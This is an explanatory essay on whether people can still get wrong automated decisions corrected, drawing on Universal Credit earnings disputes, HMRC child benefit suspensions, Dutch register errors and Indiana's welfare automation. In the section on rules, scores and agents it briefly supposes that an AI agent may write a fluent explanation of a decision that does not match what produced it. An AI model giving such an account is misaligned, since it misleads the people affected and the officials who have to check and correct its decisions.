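# Loss of human oversight: can people still intervene when automated systems run their affairs?

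## What does it take to get a wrong automated decision put right?

Governments and companies now leave many routine decisions about people to software, such as how much benefit a family gets, which payments look fraudulent and whose account stays open. Some of these decisions are wrong, as some were when clerks made them. Human oversight means, among other things, that somebody can spot the mistake and change the outcome. Critics of automation fear that institutions which install these systems also let go of the people who used to do this, leaving those affected with a formal right of appeal but little practical chance of changing anything. Others answer that officials were often slow or unfair themselves, and that software saves many people from filling in forms and waiting in queues. Judging between these views requires a clear picture of how a wrong decision gets corrected, which is easier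 to get from a small, routine case than from a scandal.

Universal Credit is the main means-tested benefit for people of working age in Britain. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) calculates each award monthly, and for most employees it receives the earnings figure automatically. The employer's payroll software reports wages to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), a data feed carries the figure to the DWP, and the award goes up or down. *You reap what you code* (2023), a study of the benefit by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), describes a lone parent with a child under two and a zero-hours job who received nothing one month because the feed had supplied a wrong earnings figure. Her employer suspected that a reset of the wages system had sent a cumulative total instead of a month's pay, but could not trace the event.

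Nobody at the DWP chose to stop her money. Hers was an automated decision, one that software makes about a person or in effect settles before any human looks at it. British law does not treat it as a decision. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) explains that a change resulting from the earnings feed gives a claimant nothing to appeal against until she disputes the figure and asks for a formal decision. The DWP should then issue one within 14 days. After that she can request a "mandatory reconsideration", an internal review that claimants must normally go through before they can appeal to an independent tribunal. Turn2us' guide *How do I challenge a Universal Credit (UC) decision?*, last reviewed in February 2026, still includes the separate earnings dispute.

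According to a government answer on the website Parallel Parliament, 99.8% of employer returns were correct over twelve months. But a correct record can still produce a bad result. Human Rights Watch found that the DWP's program ignored how often people were paid, so it overestimated their earnings in some months and underestimated them in others. The figure also doesn't show what happens to the remaining 0.2%. Between January 2016 and February 2018, the DWP passed 10,698 disputed cases to HMRC to check with employers, according to a freedom-of-information reply in the advisers' forum thread *RTI earnings disputes submitted to HMRC by UC claimants since January 2016*.

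### The five steps of correction

A wrong decision is put right only if five steps succeed. The person has to learn of the decision (notice), reach someone (contact), find out the reason (explanation) and find somebody with the power to change the decision (authority), and the change has to last (lasting correction). CPAG's material is a good guide to how each step can fail, but not to how often. CPAG worked from about 2,500 cases in its own early-warning system and interviews with 28 claimants and 13 advisers, and people whose claims run smoothly seldom see a welfare adviser.

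Notice can come too late to be much use. In 2025 HMRC matched child benefit claims against air-travel records to find families who had moved abroad. It suspended payments to 23,794 claimants when it wrote to ask them for proof of residence, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). In 59% of the matches it investigated, HMRC either found the claimant eligible or removed them from the exercise after checking payroll records. Some people get no notice at all. One of the twenty Israeli benefit claimants interviewed for Holler and Tarshish's *Administrative Burden in Citizen-State Encounters* waited two years for back payments because a single document was missing and nobody had told her. She found out through a friend's sister-in-law who worked at the agency.

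The lone parent contacted the DWP by helpline and through her journal, the online message thread for Universal Credit claimants. Staff could tell her only that a dispute was open and that a case manager would be in touch. She offered payslips and bank statements but got no link to upload them. Other claimants can't send journal messages at all, because the DWP freezes the journal when it refuses a claim or ends an award. They can still read old messages, but to contact the DWP they have to phone, write a letter, or print and post a form. One adviser described a woman in a refuge during the pandemic who had no printer and no open library or advice centre to go to. She reached an adviser through her support worker, and the problem was resolved almost immediately after the adviser's office sent the DWP a letter threatening legal action.

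Staff often explain an automated decision by reading the calculation back. A claimant whom CPAG calls Timothy paid £860 of a £1,560 rent because he had the bigger room, but the software split the rent evenly between the two tenants. He needed to know which input to contest. Instead, over about six weeks, several officials restated the figures on his file, including a third bedroom that he said did not exist. Someone also told him that a spare-room rule applied, and then that he could get only 85% of the rent. He was ready to accept this until his adviser pressed him to keep challenging the decision, and the DWP eventually paid the full amount.

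The authority step depends on two powers that a front-line official (a caseworker, clerk or support agent who deals directly with the people affected) may lack. Discretion is the freedom to depart from the standard outcome in a particular case. An override is the power to replace the system's output with a different decision that takes effect. Ben, another of CPAG's interviewees, showed his job-centre adviser a bank statement proving that he had received no pay in the month in question. "I'm not a decision maker, so I can't change this," she replied, and offered a technical investigation without saying how long it would take.

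The regulations let the DWP set the feed aside when its figure is wrong and use payslips and bank statements instead, but nobody at the desk where Ben sat had the power to do that. In an older and purely anecdotal forum thread, *Incorrect earnings issue. tips please*, an adviser complained that officials accepted a client had never received the money but kept basing payments on the recorded figure. Some people do eventually reach someone with the authority to correct the error. One lone parent in CPAG's study, whose job centre turned her away over much the same error, won her appeal.

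A correction also has to last. Victoria stopped receiving jobseeker's allowance when she started work in January 2020, but the software kept deducting £316.77 a month from her Universal Credit as though she still received it. Her case manager agreed with her and refunded the money. But each override covered only one monthly assessment, so the deduction came back, and she had to keep asking for five months while a technical team looked for the fault. In *Administrative errors and the burden of correction and consequence*, Widlak and Peeters (2020) distinguish the burden of getting an error corrected from the burden of living with its effects, and argue that data-sharing between agencies makes matters worse. More recently, the payroll software company Staffology described in *Incorrect pension figures reported to HMRC and Department for Work and Pensions* how wrong figures went to the government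 between March and May 2026. Although the fault had a single source, each employee who thinks it changed their award must open a separate dispute.

In real disputes, people go back and forth between the steps, and some skip one. Ben, for example, knew exactly what had gone wrong before he walked in. The steps also apply to problems that software didn't cause. Much of the trouble described in the Israeli interviews came from lost paperwork and fax machines, and several claimants there were glad of the new online services.

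### Why a right of appeal can exist while recourse is rare

Recourse is a person's practical ability to get a decision about them changed. Legal writing mostly deals with the formal right to do so. Pasquale argues in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) that in all but trivial cases a person should be able to put their case, get a judgment from a human being, hear the reasons and appeal. A state could grant all of these rights and still correct few of its mistakes, because a challenge can fail at each step, and these risks compound.

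The table uses invented numbers to show what might happen to 1,000 wrong decisions. Each probability applies only to people who got through the steps above it.

| Step | Chance of success (invented) | People still in the running, of 1,000 | Share corrected if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.8 | 800 | 19% |
| Contact | 0.7 | 560 | 22% |
| Explanation | 0.6 | 336 | 25% |
| Authority | 0.5 | 168 | 30% |
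| Lasting correction | 0.9 | 151 | 17% |

Multiplying the five probabilities, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9, gives 0.1512, so about 15% of the wrong decisions are corrected, even though each step succeeds at least half the time and all 1,000 people had a right of appeal throughout. Improving the weakest step helps most, because making a step certain divides the total by that step's probability. If everyone who reached the authority step found an official able to override the decision, the share corrected would double to about 30%. Perfect notice would raise it only to about 19%.

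Staff in the office see only the 336 people who know what is wrong and ask for a change. They grant half of these requests, so the system would seem generous to them, because the 664 people who did not get that far appear in no statistic.

The model is crude because it leaves out second attempts, which matter a good deal. One adviser in CPAG's study tells colleagues to keep sending the same argument in different words until the DWP agrees. The model also assumes that if a step were fixed, the extra people who got past it would do as well at later steps as the others. Finally, it leaves out time. The median wait for a mandatory reconsideration was 51 days in October 2022, and over the preceding year nearly one in ten took five months or more. Even people who win may go without rent money while they wait.

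Nobody can put real values into the table for Universal Credit, because the data is missing. When CPAG asked how long earnings disputes take, the DWP replied that it does not collate the figures, and the published waiting times cover only the requests that officials registered. People who never ask for a correction are even harder to count. Ranchordas (2024) suggests that citizens who cannot see administrative law at work in a digital service may not use their rights or contest a decision that goes against them.

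### Rules, scores and agents

Universal Credit's calculation follows fixed rules. Other automated decisions rely on a score from a statistical model trained on past cases, such as an estimate of how likely a claim is to be fraudulent. The newest kind is made by AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out a series of steps themselves, such as reading a file, writing to the person and closing the case. Explaining a decision probably gets harder with each of these kinds. With fixed rules, one can point to the line and the input that produced the result. A score combines many variables, and an agent can write a fluent explanation that may not match what produced the outcome.

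Most of the famous failures, though, involved simple rules. Pasquale recounts how Australia's Robodebt scheme reclaimed benefits on the basis of flawed data, false assumptions about people's circumstances and a misreading of the law. Michigan's MiDAS system billed more than 40,000 people for unemployment benefits, and 93% of the charges later proved wrong. The Dutch childcare benefit scandal is a partial exception, since the tax authority also used a risk-scoring model. A mistaken assumption in a short program can do a lot of harm if the program is applied to everyone and few people can stop it.

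Institutions often answer that they keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve the system's output before it takes effect. HMRC told the National Audit Office something similar about child benefit, saying that there was no automated decision-making because staff suspended each payment. This is hard to accept in full. A pilot had checked payroll records before any suspension, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC dropped that early check for the full exercise because it had only temporary staff available and thought the check took too much judgement for them. That left only the travel match and a few simpler filters before payments stopped. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports that an HMRC official told MPs the travel data "should only be the start of an enquiry", but HMRC suspended payments at that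 start. The first suspension looks to have been effectively an automated decision. The later decisions to end a claim look much less automated, because staff weighed the evidence that families sent in.

### One person, one institution, a whole society

Loss of human oversight can mean three things: a person cannot intervene in a decision about them, an institution can no longer correct its own system, or a society can no longer steer its institutions. Writers on this subject often treat these as one claim, but each can be true without the others, and each is supported by a different kind of evidence.

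The evidence for the claim about individuals comes from interviews, casework, audits and appeal statistics, all of them incomplete. The Israeli study, for instance, included only people who eventually won their benefit, so it leaves out anyone who gave up.

An institution's ability to correct its own system depends on how quickly it finds a fault and whether anyone there can still change the software. The evidence comes from audits and official inquiries. Victoria's case manager could correct her payment each month, but for at least five months the DWP did not stop its software from undoing the correction. By contrast, HMRC changed its child benefit exercise within two to four weeks of problems appearing, though many eligible parents had a miserable time, and some faced a 14-page letter and over 70 questions. It brought back the payroll check, let people confirm their eligibility by telephone,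 and from March 2026 gave claimants a month to prove their case before it suspended payments. HMRC had also failed to notice, until the exercise was under way, that the travel data now went back five years instead of one. Researchers who write about "meaningful human control" are mostly asking whether institutions can correct their own systems in this way.

The claim about society has the least direct evidence, and the child benefit case, if anything, counts against it. Journalists and a parliamentary committee took up the case, HMRC apologised and changed its process, and its chief executive was still reporting to the committee in September (Marks, 2026). Those who fear a wider loss rely on arguments about incentives and long-run dependence, above all the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI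 replaces human participation. Reaching that conclusion from Ben's case requires assuming at least that failures like his accumulate faster than institutions repair them, and that elections, courts, the press and customers' freedom to go elsewhere weaken at the same time.

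## How can automation remove the people who correct errors?

Ben's adviser at the job centre could see from his bank statement that the recorded pay was wrong, but she could not correct it. Institutions can leave staff in her position in several ways, or do without such staff altogether. A budget cut can close a help desk, and a strict statute can stop a caseworker making exceptions, before anyone installs a computer, so critics of digital government, who tend to blame software for all of this, seem too hasty. A fair way to test whether software is responsible in each case is to ask whether the same thing would have happened on paper.

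### Discretion moves to the designers

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that welfare workers, police officers and other front-line officials in effect make policy through the routines they invent to cope with heavy workloads and rules that never quite fit the cases. If he is right, an agency that replaces these officials also changes its policy, even when the law stays the same.

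Dutch student grants show how such a replacement can happen. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the officials who awarded scholarships once decided for themselves whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. Most of them knew their students, and they sometimes called a student or the dean to ask about the student's progress. When shopkeeper parents kept no proper accounts, an official estimated their income. This freedom also allowed unfair decisions. A girl could get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

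The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first only to store information and print the officers' decisions. But automating a step meant standardising it, so the department had to formalise more and more of the assessment. Bovens and Zouridis call an office at this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. Officials still have contact with the public, but fixed templates and decision trees leave them little discretion. In a system-level bureaucracy, the front-line officials are gone, and system analysts and software designers have the most influence. A designer now decides what counts as income once, for everyone, and has no direct contact with applicants. A designer who shared one official's odd views about sewing would harm every girl who applied, whereas the official harmed only the girls whose files he handled.

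Bovens and Zouridis think technology has almost perfected the application of the law, and they are not hostile to the change. They worry about the designers' unsupervised power and about fairness in difficult cases.

Formally, officials would have lost much of this discretion even without software. Long before it, superiors countersigned decisions, municipal lawyers checked welfare workers' decisions in advance, and courts held officials to principles such as equality and proportionality. The student grants scheme was also growing, and officials can't know every applicant to a mass scheme. A statute with a fixed scale of grants would have constrained a clerk almost as much as software did. Software mainly removes the remaining leeway. A clerk can bend a strict rule or quietly accept a late form, but an online form that rejects late entries does so every time. Some discretion survives, because,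 as Raso and Adelmant point out in *Bureaucracy*, a benefit calculated by software still depends on how a caseworker describes the applicant in the data. That discretion is probably harder for the applicant to notice, let alone challenge.

### Work moves to the citizen

When an agency puts its applications online, applicants do the typing and checking that clerks used to do. Scholars use the term "administrative burden" for the time, learning and distress involved in dealing with an institution. Raso and Adelmant argue that digital systems move bureaucratic work instead of eliminating it, and that claimants, employers and charities end up doing much of it.

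*The Hidden Costs of Digital Self-Service* (Rydén and de Andrade, 2023) describes some of this in benefit offices in Norway and Brazil, drawing on interviews with 24 applicants and other visitors. The Norwegian offices steered people towards self-service stations. When no staff were free, visitors asked each other, the security guard or the researcher observing them for help. In Brazil, one person had phoned 20 times that day to book an appointment because the system kept failing. A man who helped applicants through the process described his help as charity, but he expected them to pay a tithe to the church once the benefit arrived. The sample is small and over-represents people with problems, since anyone who managed the whole process on a phone had little reason to visit an office.

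The most important way clerks corrected errors was probably one that nobody recorded. A clerk who takes a form in person may notice the wrong box or a missing payslip and fix the problem on the spot, before it leads to a wrong decision. Self-service removes this check. One interviewee in Brazil was dealing with a problem in a relative's or client's registration and did not know whether she had caused it by making a mistake in the app.

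Automation made this shift easier, but in Brazil the shortage of staff came first. In 2014 the national social security institute expected 46% of its workforce to retire. It hurried through a digital programme between 2017 and 2019, moved counter staff to processing claims, and then restricted office visits so that people had to make nearly all applications remotely. Even without the app, the institute would have lost the staff, and the queues would presumably have grown. Ranchordás and Scarcella, in *Automated Government for Vulnerable Citizens*, likewise describe budget cuts as a reason governments turned to automation.

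The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, announced in February 2025 that it would cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000. Later that year it put an automated voice agent on its national telephone line, and it has since reported shorter waits. The staffing target was part of a government-wide drive to cut the federal workforce, so many of the jobs would probably have gone even without the voice agent. Shorter waits help callers with simple questions, but they don't measure how many people got a wrong record corrected.

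In business the link to AI can be more direct. CNBC reported in September 2025 that Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, had said AI agents let him cut customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells such agents, so he had a reason to credit them. The payments firm Klarna had made similar claims for its AI assistant, but by then it was recruiting people for customer service again.

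Dutch councils use scan cars, vehicles with cameras that read number plates, for parking checks that wardens used to do on foot. Dutch News (2026) reported that the data protection authority had found shortcomings that affected disabled people and those who struggle with digital parking. A warden can see a disabled badge behind a windscreen, but a check of number plates alone will miss it. The authority asked councils to strengthen physical checks and to find out how many of their fines were wrong, which suggests that some councils didn't know.

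Sometimes automation removes the work altogether. Norway pays child benefit automatically from government databases, so parents need no form and no caseworker, and most of them presumably have nothing to correct. Raso and Adelmant worry about what happens if a record later casts doubt on a person's entitlement. The work then returns all at once, and the person has to prove that the data is wrong, as many Australians did under Robodebt. They also warn against assuming that people always want to deal with a human official. Canada automatically approves some low-risk tourist visa applications from China and India, and officers look only at the rest, so an application that reaches an officer is one the software has flagged.

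### Shared databases copy the error

The case against automation is stronger when agencies share data. The Netherlands keeps official registers of residents, addresses, vehicles and so on, and the law requires public bodies to use them. People give their details only once, but an error in a record then reaches every agency that uses it.

Widlak, van Eck and Peeters, in *Towards Principles of Good Digital Administration*, reconstruct the case of a single mother they call Saskia. A thief took her car on 30 April 1998, and she reported it to the police that day. The police found the car the next day. They sent the vehicle registration authority an end date for the theft, and the authority made her the registered owner again, but nobody told her. In August she received a reminder to have the car tested, and tax demands followed. When she complained, the tax authority replied that she owned a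 car according to the vehicle register, and the vehicle authority insisted that its register was correct.

She paid for years to stay out of trouble. Then she lost her job and could no longer pay, and the state's collection agency started to pursue her. In 2011 she finally got her name off the registration, which stopped new bills but did not cancel the old ones. In March 2014 she wrote by hand to the mayor of Rotterdam, whose office investigated and discovered what the police had done in 1998. The police apologised in writing that September, and because of their letter the tax authority agreed to cancel what she still owed.

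Saskia also had trouble recovering the money she had already paid. The tax authority could not look back more than five years. The vehicle authority refused to change the registration retroactively because this “would severely harm the integrity of the registry”. The collection agency told her that she was no longer in its system and that it had passed the money on years before. By 2014 she had more or less obtained the correction, but she still had debts. Widlak and Peeters based their distinction between the burden of correction and the burden of consequence on this case.

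The Dutch interior minister, Raymond Knops, gave a different account in written answers printed in the *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2020), a record of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. He said that, as far as anyone could trace, the vehicle authority first heard in May 2011 that Saskia no longer had the car, and that it ended her registration eleven days later. He blamed a change that was not passed on in time, followed by poor communication between organisations. He denied any automated decision-making, saying that an enforcement officer at the vehicle authority established each offence.

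If Knops is right about 2011, the vehicle authority dealt with the registration quickly once somebody gave it the right information, and Saskia's problem for thirteen years was that nobody had explained where the fault lay. His point about the enforcement officer is weaker, and resembles HMRC's point about the staff who suspended child benefit. The officer could rely only on the authority's own register, so the data match had probably already determined the outcome.

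Another of Knops's answers helps explain why such errors are so hard to undo. A member of parliament asked why agencies exchange data automatically but do not correct it automatically. Knops replied that agencies do exchange changes to the data, but that a person usually has to reconsider decisions already made on wrong data. Even a retroactive change in the vehicle register leaves existing fines in place. An error can therefore spread automatically, while its effects have to be corrected by hand at one agency after another, with the citizen taking the paperwork to each.

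Both the computers and the law contributed to this. Until 2017 the country's highest administrative court upheld the vehicle authority's reluctance to change old registrations, reasoning that third parties must be able to rely on the register. Under the same case law, a paper register would have been just as hard to correct. A court ruling, not new software, led the authority to its current practice of ending a registration retroactively if it is certain that the vehicle no longer exists.

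More data-sharing might even have prevented some of these errors. NJCM's *European Court* describes Steven Romet, a man from Maastricht who reported his driving licence stolen in November 1995. Over the next sixteen months, the authorities registered 1,737 vehicles in his name. According to the judgment on lagen.nu, people apparently just presented the stolen licence. An automatic alert from the police would have made the licence useless. In 2012, the European Court of Human Rights found that the failure to invalidate it had violated his right to private life.

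Other people have had problems like Saskia's, though Knops called her case unique and its length may be. Dutch News' *Minor government errors have a major impact* (2014) covered an audit office report that included a man who kept getting fines for his stolen motorbike and a family who lost benefits because a register wrongly listed them as having emigrated. Dutch News' *Hundreds of criminal convictions undermined by admin errors* (2025) reported that the same office had found at least 867 criminal convictions under the wrong name, some because of identity fraud and others because of typing mistakes. These cases don't show how often such errors happen, and automatic sharing may well prevent more mistakes than it spreads.

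Data can cause trouble even when there is no error at the source to correct. *We are not our data* (2026), by the digital rights campaign group Bits of Freedom, points out that one organisation takes "income" to mean a monthly salary, while another includes benefits and allowances. The group has a side in this argument, but the example is a good one, because an official who uses a figure collected under another organisation's definition will struggle to explain it.

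### Responsibility ends up with nobody

Widlak and colleagues describe a second case in which every office acted correctly by its own standards. Piet managed the affairs of his father, who was in hospital and needed permanent care. One public body assessed his father's eligibility for long-term care and backdated it. Another used the backdated start date to charge a personal contribution of €850 a month, beginning three months before the care did. Piet complained, then sued the body that sent the bills. The judge ruled that this body could trust the date it had received and had no duty to check it.

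In *On Violence* (1970), the philosopher Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody", an intricate system of offices in which no single person can be held responsible. She thought it the most tyrannical kind of rule, because even a tyrant's subjects have someone to demand an answer from. Dan Davies, a former bank analyst, uses the term "accountability sink" in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) for an arrangement that cuts the connection between the people a decision affects and anyone who could change it. For example, an airline employee may have to turn a passenger away under a policy she didn't write. The passenger can complain to her, but his complaint won't reach the person who set the policy.

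Automation isn't necessary to remove the people who correct errors. Arendt was writing about offices full of paper, and Davies's accountability sinks are often company policies. Piet lost three months' contributions because of a legal ruling about who may rely on whom. An accountability sink isn't always bad, since a clerk who can point to a rule is harder to bribe or bully.

Data-sharing does make the chain longer and its links harder to see. In a paper office, whoever took the decision usually held the file. Widlak and colleagues argue that automated exchange separates the two, so the body that collects the data doesn't know how others will use it, and the body that decides can't check where it came from. They want the deciding body to answer for the data it uses, whoever supplied it. In Piet's case, that would have meant a refund, or at least a telephone call to the assessors.

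Officials also defer to the data when they don't have to. Simone, the third person in the study, bought a house in Amsterdam and received property tax bills for two. The city took fourteen months to deal with her complaint, then told her that its records showed her as the owner of the second house. Its staff had never checked the land registry, which listed an investment fund as the owner. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. Clerks also trusted their files over the person at the counter when those files were card indexes, however. Simone got the land registry extract herself, sent it with other papers to the municipal ombudsman, and soon heard that the city would correct its mistake.

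Putting one person with plenty of authority in charge did not settle Saskia's case. In 2018 Knops took it over on behalf of all the agencies involved, called their directors together and met her himself. He told her he was sorry, and the agencies corrected her bills as far back as they could. But the two sides never agreed on compensation. In March 2020, twenty-two years after the theft, he reported in a further entry in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2020) that the talks had failed and his role was over. He said he had gone to the limits of what the law allowed.

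### Small acts of forgiveness disappear

Officials used to overlook some of the mistakes people make on forms. Ranchordás (2022), in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State*, argues that this is becoming less common as government goes digital. She defines empathy as the ability to understand a situation from another person's perspective, which in practice often meant that an official overlooked a first mistake. She cites research showing that Michigan's MiDAS was more likely than a person to treat a small mistake as a sign of fraud. The change does the most harm to people who make the most mistakes, such as those who read poorly or are in a crisis.

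Unlike in the other mechanisms, the data here is accurate. The person missed the deadline and the decision is correct under the rules, so there may be nothing to appeal, and only somebody with the discretion to be lenient can help.

In *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, Ranchordás (2024) argues that agencies should consider people's different abilities when they design a service, and should later be able to forgive honest mistakes in limited circumstances. She considers a general power to make exceptions unrealistic because it would conflict with consistency and the rule of law. The example of the student grants department supports her caution. The official who overlooked one student's mistake may also have cut the girl's grant because of her sewing. No statistics exist on how often officials forgave people in the past or whom they forgave, but they probably didn't treat everyone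 equally.

Strict laws can prevent officials from forgiving mistakes even without software, and Dutch politicians seem to have concluded that they did. Dutch News' *Van Hijum proposes law ending sanctions for “honest mistakes”* (2025) describes a plan to give government agencies more scope to overlook honest errors, which they would hardly need if software had been the only obstacle. Amsterdam has adopted a "right to be wrong", under which, in the mayor's words, “the burden of proof is with government”. A supporter quoted in Dutch News' *To err is human* (2023) blamed a ten-year obsession with efficiency for civil servants “who are forced to be inhumane”, a management problem that can arise just as easily without automation.

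Waiving a penalty doesn't stop the next one either, just as Victoria's refunds didn't stop her deductions. ProDemos' *Uitwerking casus Nationale ombudsman voor docenten* (2022), teaching material on a Dutch ombudsman case, describes a Mrs M. who kept receiving new fines even though the agencies were willing to waive her vehicle taxes and fines. A meeting between the ombudsman and three of the agencies finally revealed that someone had supplied false details when registering the vehicle, and that none of the agencies had corrected the register.

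Software does not have to be less forgiving than officials, who are not always kind. The Regulatory Review's *Building Empathy Into an Automated State* (2024) argues that automation could make government better able to offer empathy if it manages the change well. The Dutch vehicle authority has taken a small step in this direction. According to Knops, when its records show a third fine for a missing insurance policy or roadworthiness test, its staff now contact the owner to find out what is wrong and try to help. A clerk working from a paper file might never have noticed that it was the third fine. If the rule had existed in 1998, Saskia might have received a telephone call within a year or two.

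## Are people worse off when officials are replaced by automated systems?

To learn whether people in general do worse without officials, researchers need to compare places that lost their officials with similar places that kept them. Cases like Ben's and Saskia's don't show how many others had no trouble, or how a clerk would have treated Ben and Saskia. The US state of Indiana made such a comparison possible by accident. It moved welfare administration to call centres and online forms in some counties, and the system worked so badly that the state never extended it to the rest.

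### Indiana's accidental experiment

In 2006 Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, announced that he would modernise a welfare system he described as full of errors, fraud and poor service. State officials also feared that close relationships between caseworkers and clients invited fraud. One caseworker had colluded with members of a church congregation to take $62,000 in benefits. That December the state awarded IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion, and about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres.

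Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, describe what this meant for applicants. Previously, each caseworker had a set of families, met them in person and guided them through the application. Under IBM, a computer put tasks into a queue and callers spoke to a different operator each time. Staff often treated mistakes on forms as refusals to cooperate, and rejection notices didn't say what the mistakes were. Clients had to resubmit any documents that the state held only on paper, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 documents had gone missing. According to the state's later court complaint against IBM, one woman lost her benefits because she missed a renewal interview while in hospital with terminal cancer, even though she had rung the call centre to explain.

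This arrangement was only partly automated. People still answered the telephones, and the state kept the final say on who was eligible. But clients lost an official who knew their case and could tell them what was missing.

IBM's system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. The state halted the expansion in January 2009, when the system covered 59 of 92 counties and 48% of the caseload. The state ended the contract that December and moved eligibility decisions back to local offices.

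Wu and Meyer linked records on nearly 3 million recipients to tax data. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in enrolment in the automated counties with the change in the others. A before-and-after comparison would have misled them, because the recession was pushing up demand for benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that enrolment rose by 10% in the counties that kept their caseworkers and fell by 6.5% in those that lost them. Without the new system, 100 recipients in an automated county would have become 110. Instead there are 93.5, which is 15% fewer.

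The method assumes that, without automation, enrolment would have moved in parallel in both groups of counties. Food assistance enrolment had done so for 18 years, although the automated counties were poorer and more rural, and unemployment kept moving in parallel after the change. Wu and Meyer left out the two most populous counties, which were unlike any of the automated ones. They also checked Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, and found almost no effect. The American Economic Journal: Economic Policy has accepted the paper for publication.

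These are their estimates of how far enrolment in the automated counties fell below the level in the others:

| Programme | How often recipients renew | Gap after one year | Gap four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food assistance (SNAP) | Every 6 to 12 months | 15% | 3%, not statistically significant |
| Cash assistance (TANF) | Every 6 months | 24% | None |
| Medicaid (health cover) | Every 12 months | 4% | 2% |

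Each renewal gave the office another chance to lose a document, and people on cash assistance also had to report every change in their income. To check whether the programmes' results differed only because their recipients did, Wu and Meyer followed people who were on all three before the rollout. Over three years, their enrolment fell by 11.5% in cash assistance and 4.2% in food assistance, and barely at all in Medicaid. They dealt with the same call centres for all three programmes, so the paperwork each programme required probably explains most of the difference.

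The lasting gap in Medicaid suggests that some people never returned to the program, even after caseworkers were brought back. But this is the weakest of the findings. IBM's system was introduced in whole groups of counties at once, and when Wu and Meyer accounted for this in their margins of error, the Medicaid results were no longer statistically significant.

### Who dropped out

The new system affected different people at different stages. People who joined food assistance in the automated counties had past incomes 8.9% lower and disability rates 6.7% higher than the comparison predicted, so the applicants who gave up tended to be the better-off ones. Some economists consider this a useful effect of a tedious application, because the tedium deters people with little to gain.

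At renewal, by contrast, people who left food assistance had incomes 7.9% lower than expected and disability rates 5.1% higher, so the system was dropping people who needed the help more. Wu and Meyer suggest that hassle drives away both the least and the most needy. The least needy are found mostly among new applicants, whereas the most needy stay on benefits longer and so face more renewals. This doesn't show in an average over all recipients. Those who remained on food assistance were slightly poorer than before, which a state could easily present as better targeting.

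Some of the people dropped from the rolls were probably not entitled to benefits. Audits found that the share of food assistance cases with overpayments fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the country as a whole, and reducing fraud had been one of the aims. But the audits cover the whole state, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the automated counties. Enrolment is also only a rough measure of harm, since a 15% fall does not mean 15% of recipients wrongly lost their food assistance.

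The bigger problem is that several things changed at once, which makes it hard to tell how much the loss of caseworkers mattered. Families lost personal help just as the office became stricter about mistakes, lost their paperwork and stopped answering the phone. A competent contractor with enough operators might have caused a much smaller fall. One small hint that the caseworkers themselves mattered is that enrolment in Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, also fell by 2–3% in the automated counties. IBM had no role in that programme, but caseworkers may have been telling people about it.

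### When an office closes and the rules stay the same

The effect of human help is easier to isolate when software doesn't replace it. The US Social Security Administration closed 118 of its field offices from 2000 onwards, mostly without moving anything important to a computer. Staff in these offices help people apply for disability benefits, which involves long forms and a lot of medical evidence, but examiners in separate state offices make the medical decision. A closure therefore removes nearby help without changing the rules or who makes the decision.

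Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. All these areas eventually lost an office, so the comparison is fair even though the agency didn't choose offices at random, as long as the timing of each closure was more or less arbitrary. They found nothing that consistently predicted the timing. After a closure, applications fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. Both effects lasted at least two years.

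The number of recipients fell by a larger percentage than the number of applications, which suggests that the closures did not mainly put off people with weak claims. In a typical zip code, 3.3 fewer people applied each quarter and 2.6 fewer received benefits. If those who still applied did as well as before, nearly four in five of those who were put off would have qualified. Some people may instead have applied without help and failed because their evidence was incomplete, but they too would have lost the benefit because of the closure. The losses were largest among people with moderately severe conditions and little education.

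Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at neighbouring offices, where the average wait for walk-in visitors grew by about five minutes and processing took 3.4 days longer. They attribute only 4% to longer drives, and the rest to other difficulties of switching offices. Staff could generally transfer to another office in the region, so people lost easy access to help more than they lost the helpers themselves. The study is therefore an imperfect test of what happens when the staff disappear altogether, though that effect would presumably be larger.

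Whether the closures are a bad idea depends on who ought to receive disability benefits. Using the government's standard of severity, Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures' costs to society are 5.4 times their benefits, for a net cost of $1.2 billion across all 118 closures. They estimate a net gain if only the most severely disabled applicants deserve support.

Of the studies that measure what people lose, this one comes closest to separating the effect of losing human help from the effect of bad software. Its 16% and Indiana's 15% describe different programmes and populations, so their closeness is probably a coincidence and doesn't show that losing the caseworkers explains nearly everything that went wrong in Indiana. Both studies measure how many people get or keep a benefit, but not how many wrong decisions people tried and failed to get changed, so they are better evidence about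 access to benefits than about recourse.

### Simple programmes and complicated ones

Whether automation reduces errors seems to depend on how complex the programme is. *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens* (Young, Compton and colleagues, 2024) used audits of US unemployment insurance and found that more complex programmes had more errors, and that the effect of automation varied with complexity. According to the Digital Government Hub's summary of the study, automation improved accuracy in simpler programmes but could increase errors in more complex ones.

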